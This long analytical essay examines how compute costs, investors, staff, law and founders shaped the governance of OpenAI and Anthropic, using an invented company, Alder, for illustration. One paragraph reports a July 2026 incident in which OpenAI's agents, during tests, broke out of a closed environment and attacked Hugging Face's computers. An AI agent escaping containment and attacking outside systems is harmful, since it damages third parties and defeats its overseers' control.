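Langdon Winner, who had argued that some machines require a particular form of authority, became one of the constructivists' main critics. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), he objected that they study the groups that take part in an argument over a technology and overlook people who never get a say. He also thought they neglected the deeper economic and political structures that keep some options from being discussed. At Alder, a list of relevant social groups would include the cloud company alongside the safety testers, although only the cloud company can switch off the chips.

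In a later essay that Zachary quotes, Winner agreed that constructivist ideas were useful for reconstructing past choices but called them "distinctly impotent" on present ones. Zachary largely agrees and wants scholars to pay more attention to the constraints that technological systems impose.

Tudge and Schmitt (2026) reply to him in the same magazine, in *Acting Upon Us*. They argue that determinism suits people who have gained wealth and power through technology, because it "casts their choices as inevitable", and that people can rebuild what people have built. Their main example from industry is DeepSeek, which put efficiency ahead of scale. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because American export controls had limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. But that scarcity came partly from a political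 decision in Washington.

A more direct answer to Winner is to add an analysis of power to the method. Pinch and Bijker had planned to connect their groups to the wider society, but in 1984 they left most of that work for later. Hans Klein and Daniel Lee Kleinman took it up in *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), which uses organisational sociology and political economy to explain how social structures affect the design of technology. A researcher studying Alder this way would ask who pays for the chips, who can dismiss the testers and who has a legal right to object. A Marxist would ask the same questions, but the two might still disagree about whether economic needs explain the answers, or whether courts, professions and organised staff can change them for long.

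People with little formal power can influence a design as potential customers. By 1890, for example, bicycle makers were exhibiting many safety bicycles for women because they expected women to buy them. Many of the people a misused AI model could harm are not its customers, so they have no such influence over its maker unless a legislature or a court gives it to them.

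## Whether the cost of compute remade OpenAI's governance

OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015, and it has given the cost of compute as a main reason for both changes. Two state attorneys general were also involved in the second change, and their role helps separate the effects of money from those of law.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory with no products or revenue. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) says it at first expected progress to depend more on top researchers' ideas than on huge clusters of chips. Donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, a co-founder. Amazon gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google each gave $50 million or more. The total was at least $239 million.

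By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that better models would need far more compute. It estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That was about 40 times what donors had given. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor who studies venture capital, says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that being a non-profit also made it hard for OpenAI to pay staff in shares.

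OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company that could sell shares but was controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

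Investors accepted these terms. The company raised more than $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, both in 2019. Microsoft invested another $10 billion within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though much of that was probably cloud credits. OpenAI thus raised more than the $10 billion it had originally estimated it would need while the non-profit had control and profits were capped, but by then $10 billion was no longer enough.

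Investors affected what OpenAI worked on. By 2020 the company had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. From then on, delaying a launch could cost the company sales, whereas delaying a research paper had not.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The board had a clear legal right to do this. No shareholder could outvote the directors, whose duty was to the charity's purpose. Yet Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

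Cohen's distinction between rights and powers fits this case. The board had the right to choose the chief executive, but staff and Microsoft could together take away most of what he managed. Employees threatened to resign en masse, and Microsoft promised jobs to all of them. Staff who left would have needed chips, which Microsoft had, and Microsoft needed people who knew how to train the models. Together they could have continued the work outside the non-profit's control.

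Microsoft and OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Microsoft's share price fell when news of the dismissal broke. Some outside investors pulled out of deals to buy shares from OpenAI's staff, and considered valuing the company's shares at zero. After Altman returned, a share sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee's 0.001% stake would have grown from $290,000 to $800,000.

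Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, which doesn't fit the reading that investors overruled a board trying to stop a dangerous model. One former director said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The two accounts are compatible, since a board that relies on its chief executive for information can't oversee much if it doubts what he says. It remains unknown whether staff would have revolted if the board had told them about a specific danger.

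### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described **amoral drift**, in which a company loses its social aims even though its shareholders care about them. Their explanation starts with a takeover bid for a publicly traded company.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has a billion shares trading at $200 each and spends $1 billion a year testing for rare dangers to the public. Investors value each dollar of yearly profit at $20, so ending the tests would make Alder worth $20 billion more, or $20 a share. A bidder who plans to end them offers $210 a share. If the bid succeeds, shareholders who refused will get only $200 a share.

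One shareholder owns 1,000 shares and would gain $10,000 by accepting the bid. She would give up $100,000 rather than be the person who ended the tests, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But Alder has many shareholders, and the chance that her shares decide the outcome is perhaps one in 10,000. $100,000 multiplied by that chance is $10, much less than the $10,000 she would gain, so she sells. If the others reason as she does, the bid succeeds even though each of them would have refused it if the decision had been theirs alone.

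Alder's directors can foresee this. If they end the tests themselves, the share price rises to $220 and the bidder has nothing left to gain, so the tests end without a takeover.

Directors may also think the law leaves them no choice. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to own it. The charter of a public benefit corporation is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

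OpenAI was already safe from a takeover of this kind, because nobody could gain control by buying its shares. Hart and Zingales themselves suggested defences such as founder shares with extra votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger to OpenAI and Anthropic came from **superstakeholders**, not from the shareholders they had guarded against. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. Engineers and cloud companies that object to a decision can stop the work, rather than just sell their stake as a shareholder might.

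Paying staff in shares changes which risks they want the company to take. Suppose a cautious plan would make an engineer's shares worth $1 million, while a riskier plan has an even chance of making them worth $3 million or nothing. The riskier plan is worth $1.5 million to her on average, and if it fails she can soon find another job. A colleague paid only a salary would gain nothing from the riskier plan.

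This is a plausible account of November 2023, but the Harvard chapter describes it as speculation. Staff may also have liked Altman or resented a board that explained so little. Comparing employees with large shareholdings to those with none would help separate these motives, because loyalty shouldn't depend on the size of a shareholding.

The chapter also discusses ways to pay people without giving them this incentive. A company could award extra shares for meeting safety goals, but these awards usually depend on about three years of results, and some dangers may take decades to appear. It could also raise cash for salaries through cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so existing owners who pushed for that change would lose part of their stake. But it is difficult to find enough lenders who will accept a low return, so the need for capital limits this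 solution too.

### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation. Other companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI said it again needed more money than it had imagined. It wrote that investors were willing to fund it but "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The corporation would run the business, while the non-profit would own shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science.

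Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in this plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a rich non-profit alongside the corporation would leave the corporation too free to become a "normal company".

Less than five months later, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended non-profit control. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In the same announcement, Altman told staff that making OpenAI's services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. So OpenAI kept non-profit control while asking for more money than ever.

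OpenAI removed its cap on profits. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many developers. In December the company had said that investors needed conventional shares. The two reasons are related, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has less reason to accept a cap. This is the clearest case of OpenAI dropping one of its original restraints because of competition and the need for money.

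| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Non-profit's board | The corporation | Non-profit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors |
| Investors' profits | Up to 100 times their investment | No cap | No cap |
| Non-profit's financial claim | Profits above the caps | Shares | 26% of shares, possibly more later |
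| Non-profit's role in safety | Oversees the whole organisation | None stated | A committee that can halt releases |

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the other 47%. Although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, only the Foundation could appoint directors.

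The Foundation will also receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. This could make it an extremely rich charity, but it also gives the organisation that is supposed to restrain OpenAI a reason to favour growth. Each 1% rise in OpenAI's value from its October 2025 level would add $1.3 billion to the Foundation's wealth, so the Foundation, like the superstakeholders, has a large interest in the company's success.

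### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI had started as a charity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of OpenAI's non-profit. He agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The memorandum requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. If delaying a model by two months would cost $500 million in sales, directors could consider that loss when setting prices but not when deciding whether the model was safe.

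The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee also has an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety-related actions. It can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards.

OpenAI, not the attorneys general, created this committee. In May 2024, *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that four directors, including Altman, would make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) pointed out that this came weeks after Altman had dismantled OpenAI's safety team, which the company had promised a fifth of its compute. In September 2024, the non-profit's board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in the development and deployment of models.

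The December 2024 plan could have left this committee with little to control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025 that the plan gave the non-profit no explicit connection to AI safety or security. The attorneys general kept the committee within a non-profit that still controlled the business, and made its powers harder to take away. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to them.

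The non-profit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the agreement leaves one large gap, because the non-profit's board alone decides whether to give up the special shares on which its control depends. The arrangement therefore still relies on directors who want to keep that control.

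### Who decides whether to release a model

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal group ordinarily assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule a decision to release, but most of the information it needs comes from the company.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said that nobody had pushed back. But the coalition could not find out when or why the committee intervened. A two-day delay over missing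 paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay that drove away customers.

An incident in July 2026 involved decisions that this power may not cover. During tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that testing did not need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. None of these decisions was about a release. The committee's mandate also covers development, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff had told the committee about the earlier problems.

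The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The memorandum requires the corporation to give the non-profit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and lets the non-profit's board settle any disagreement about them. So if the committee lacks staff, the non-profit's board may not have asked for enough.

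Most members of that board also serve on the corporation's board. In October 2025, seven of the eight did. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the agreement's first year, counted nine of 11 in October 2026. The two directors who serve only the non-profit would need at least four of the others to reach a majority of six. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

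OpenAI says the overlap between its boards avoids fragmented governance, and Altman's dismissal in 2023 gives that claim some support. The directors who dismissed him seem to have misjudged how staff and Microsoft would react, perhaps because they were too removed from the business. Research on companies owned by foundations, mostly in Europe, is also mixed. Keeping foundation directors separate from managers seems to protect the mission, but these companies also do well when the directors feel like owners. A director who serves on both boards may know more about a dangerous model but be less willing to stop it.

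The second of the separate directors joined because of a condition set by the attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the requirement that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the corporation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee.

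Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that only wants to reassure investors. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither the AI industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has one vote on the non-profit's board and none on the corporation's.

### Money, individuals and law

The cost of compute explains OpenAI's 2019 change well. Donations came to a fortieth of what OpenAI thought it needed, and no change of leadership would have closed that gap. But the founders chose to compete at the frontier, and a laboratory that studied smaller models could have remained a non-profit.

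Money explains much less about who controls OpenAI now. If investors had refused to pay for compute while the non-profit kept control, OpenAI would have struggled to raise money after May 2025. But its valuation rose from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion by June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Investors did not require an end to non-profit control, even if they had said they preferred one.

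Control may still have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. By November 2026, the company had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted in its latest round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had sought. But Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* attributes the shortfall to investors' nervousness about AI.

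A sceptic can reply that investors tolerate the non-profit because they expect it to do very little, and that the high valuation therefore shows how weak its control is. An intervention by the non-profit that hurt the business would test this. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 and, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause suggests that OpenAI will accept some losses for safety, but not that the non-profit can impose them against the management's wishes.

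Individuals had most influence over the timing and the details. Altman's return in 2023 removed the directors most likely to oppose him, and a less popular chief executive might have stayed dismissed. Personal interests may also matter. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. These shareholdings make it harder to assume that the technology required every purchase of compute, though they don't prove that the contract was a bad one.

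The law best explains why the non-profit kept control. OpenAI credited its talks with the attorneys general when it changed the plan, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the talks had led to several changes. OpenAI's financial needs hadn't fallen between December and May, and Altman was in charge throughout. The attorneys general could intervene only because the founders had chosen ten years earlier to create a charity, whose assets the law protects. In Hughes's terms, an early choice was still limiting what OpenAI could do after the system around it had gained momentum.

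Private lawsuits achieved less. Musk sued to remove Altman and undo the restructuring, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed it too late.

Newer AI laws may also encourage companies to promise less. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project also claimed that California law now made those commitments binding. In May, OpenAI published a separate document to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The legal penalties apply to this document, which Not For Private Gain says is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and leaves out a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level.

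An attorney general can protect a right to appoint directors more easily than a safety culture. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. The company replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other staff more hesitant to raise a problem. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside groups would begin to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. People other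 than OpenAI's staff may then notice problems too.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it now expects to do so in 2027. Under the California terms, the corporation can't issue shares that carry a vote on directors unless the non-profit agrees, so a bidder like the one in Alder's case could buy every ordinary share on the market without gaining control of the board. But a listing would let employees see the value of their shares every day and sell them far more easily. If a safety decision halved the share price, the directors would face the same staff and suppliers who prevailed in 2023, with much more money at stake.

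## Whether Anthropic's safeguards and culture survived its growth

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter. They designed their own company to withstand commercial pressure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. If money reshaped even this company's rules and habits, that would be strong evidence for the economic view.

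The design made it harder to raise money at first. Venture capital firms turned Anthropic down for years because they distrusted its structure and its emphasis on safety, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*. Newcomer's unnamed sources say that no venture firm now owns more than 2%, and one says Anthropic wanted this so that no investor would have outsized control. But Anthropic still needed large investors, and in the year to mid-2024 it raised $7 billion, mostly from Amazon and Google, which it also depended on for chips. The structure therefore narrowed its choice of investors but did not stop it from raising money.

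### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's board has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them and can remove those four, while the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI. These powers come from five classes of shares described in the October 2026 prospectus.

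| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
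| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% covers almost everything stockholders vote on, including proposals from other investors, but not the trust's four seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so no single election could replace the whole board.

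A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the offering and still keep this vote. All seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%. A founder with $20 billion in shares who fulfilled the pledge would still have $4 billion, so the pledge weakens the financial motive to favour growth but doesn't remove it.

Investors are used to founders keeping control. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. The trust is much more unusual. It has had little time to be tested, because the directors it appoints became a majority of the board only in April 2026, as Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a forum comment.

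When Anthropic published the prospectus, four of the five trustee seats were filled. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They may be well placed to judge whether managers are honest with them, but would probably need help to judge whether an odd test result is dangerous. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also pointed out that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

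### How the founders could overrule the trust

Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described this power as a safeguard for stockholders and said the required supermajority would rise as the company's technology became more powerful. But Anthropic had not published the details, and *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune described a paper that still treated the investors' power to end the trust as a key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

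NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that, under the terms of the offering, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among stockholders with voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block its dissolution. Anthropic's investors ended up with less power over its safeguards and its founders with more, even though, on the simplest economic account, a company raising more than $100 billion would have had to give investors more.

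NPR's description doesn't make clear who could block the stockholders' vote. If the founders' 50.1% counts in it, their agreement alone would be enough. But Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee", and Mowshowitz says the founders would need the employees. If they are right, staff have some power both to protect the trust and to help end it.

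According to DT Next, the founders also control a board committee that can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. Since the trust's majority is only four to three, the choice of a single director could matter a great deal. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, said the changes before the offering "watered down" the trust's authority but didn't fundamentally change how the company is governed.

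### A dispute over delaying a model

Suppose that a new Anthropic model does unexpectedly well at breaking into test networks. The safety team asks for two more months of tests, but customers have been promised the model and Amodei wants to release it. The process in Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, and the share rules suggest how the dispute could go:

1. A testing group called the Frontier Red Team analyses what the model could do for an attacker. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are adequate. If both favour release, the safety team has lost for now.
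2. The next step depends on their argument. If it relies heavily on the claim that the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The trust can then block the plan by withholding its approval. If they argue instead that Anthropic's own safeguards are good enough, this rule doesn't apply.
3. The directors can still intervene. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They could bring the dispute to the full board, where the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and order a delay. If one of the four sided with the founders, the vote would go the other way.
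4. If the four directors do nothing, the trust can replace them. It can't dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a new board majority could. By then, however, the model might already be on sale.
5. If the directors do order a delay, the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove them. They could try to dissolve the trust, but that needs all seven founders, and a two-month delay might be over before stockholders had voted.

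The trust is therefore in a strong position if its directors learn of the problem early and vote together, but a weak one if managers tell them late or the directors see the release as a matter for engineers. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that managers defer to the board.

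Few outsiders could force the company to follow the trust's rules. According to Sharma, an investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keeps them throughout the case. At Anthropic's size, that stake is worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but an affected hospital can't enforce it at all.

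Staff and suppliers could also pressure the directors, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but they own many of the chips it uses. A trust with no other support might find it hard to maintain a delay that most staff opposed.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Greek site Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, the company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but made a small operating profit in the second quarter. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting adjustment to financing agreements. Anthropic no longer needs much outside money for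 its daily operations.

At the end of June the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. In November the public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate sale to private investors raised $26 billion. The total is about $239 billion, but the company has spent some of it since June, and existing shareholders received part of the offering's proceeds.

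Against this, Anthropic has promised to buy or lease a very large amount of compute. Press reports give very different totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives the lowest, $417 billion, and a Barron's article carried by Mint gives the highest. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, includes a round $500 billion in a list quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

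| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases of compute and infrastructure | Hoffman and colleagues |
| More than $475 billion | Agreements for compute capacity over seven to ten years | Mint, from the Wall Street Journal |
| $500 billion | Compute deals, with no breakdown | Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| More than $750 billion | Capacity agreements plus chip leases | Mint, from the Wall Street Journal |
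| About $800 billion | All compute commitments, rounded | Mowshowitz; Newmoney has "over" $800 billion |
| $900.9 billion | Long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute | Mint, from Barron's |

The $417 billion of leases and the $475 billion of capacity agreements add up to $892 billion, close to the Barron's total, so they are probably two parts of that total. Barron's also reports another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed dollar amounts.

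Anthropic can't cancel most of the capacity agreements, so it has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

A two-month delay doesn't increase these bills, but Anthropic may be unable to reduce them while it waits. Suppose it loses a tenth of its revenue for those two months, or about $1.1 billion. If it rented chips by the month, it might return some and save $0.5 billion. Under a non-cancellable contract, it would save nothing and bear the full $1.1 billion loss. Engineers could use the idle chips for safety tests or other research, which would recover some of their value.

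A loss of $1.1 billion is less than half a percent of Anthropic's $239 billion cash reserve, so it makes such a delay unattractive but comes nowhere near ruling it out. The reserve would also carry Anthropic through a much longer setback. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and costs other than compute stayed at about $16 billion a year, the company would have $51 billion a year for compute and fall $55 billion short. The reserve would cover that shortfall for more than four years. If customers moved to better models and revenue halved, it would last less than three. This calculation is rough because payments won't be spread evenly and other costs are rising. But it suggests that Anthropic can afford to be late with a model, while losing the frontier for good would be far more dangerous now that it has signed these contracts.

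Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is easier to end, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceXAI $120.5 billion through 2029, about a quarter of the capacity agreements. Anthropic could cancel to save money during a long pause, but SpaceXAI, a rival developer, could also withdraw the chips when Anthropic most needs them.

Sharma thinks that before boards approve a launch, they should ask their finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay, including its effect on staff pay. Otherwise directors may discover only during a dispute that they can't afford to use their authority. The calculation would be a useful test of Anthropic's cash reserve, because managers can also commit that cash to more chips. The NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* predicts that some of the offering's proceeds will be spent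 on chips.

Anthropic warned investors that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the prospectus on decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors bought the shares anyway. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital told DT Next, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Nobody knows how much more they would have paid without the trust. The founders' votes and the trust's seats at least protect the company from the kind of takeover bid that Hart and Zingales thought could cause amoral drift.

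### The pledge to pause

Anthropic could change its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more easily than its share structure. In earlier versions, it pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

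Suppose tests show that a model in training could help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic doesn't yet have adequate safeguards. Under the old pledge, it would have stopped regardless of what its rivals were doing. Under the new policy, the decision depends on how far ahead it is. If its lead over the nearest rival is three weeks rather than eight months, Anthropic can continue, though it still has to assess the danger in a risk report.

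Anthropic defends the change by arguing that stopping on its own may achieve little, because if less careful companies continue, the danger remains and the careful company loses its influence. Amodei argued similarly in a September essay quoted by NPR that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. The policy's approval rule reflects this reasoning by letting Anthropic compare the danger of its model with the danger that other companies' models already pose. In return, the trust gets a direct say whenever the company relies heavily on that comparison.

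Calvin listed the change among his reasons for doubting what Anthropic had become. In his view, the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that Anthropic had been the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on its internal use of models. The NDTV column makes the broader criticism that a company can always justify its speed by citing the need to keep up with rivals.

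The new condition would also work badly if every developer adopted it. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all had found the same danger. A promise to slow down whenever rivals did would be more useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can sustain a safe pace if each expects the other to respond to what it does. A company that slows down only when it is well ahead gives the companies behind it no such reason to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down as part of an industry-wide effort but not by itself, which is closer to a promise that could work.

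Lack of money is a poor explanation for the change, because four months later Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its operations were close to breaking even. Competition is a more plausible explanation, since the condition is explicitly about rivals. But Anthropic could have paused and survived, so its managers had a choice. They seem to have concluded that a pause would do little good if others continued, and might lose Anthropic its place at the frontier. They may sincerely believe this, though it also suits a company whose growth depends on staying at the frontier.

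There is also evidence that Anthropic accepts commercial losses. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed several costly decisions, including delaying the model Mythos, aggressively filtering biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. In 2026 Anthropic also paused some of its training, and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

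When the shares began trading in November, Amodei promised in a speech to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. He did not make the promise conditional on what competitors do. Nobody can enforce it, but if the directors take him at his word, they may hold the company to more than its written policy requires.

### Staff, growth and wealth

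Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and ranks AI among the most neglected dangers. The company now has more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it has at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, citing three unnamed former employees and two other unnamed people familiar with the company.

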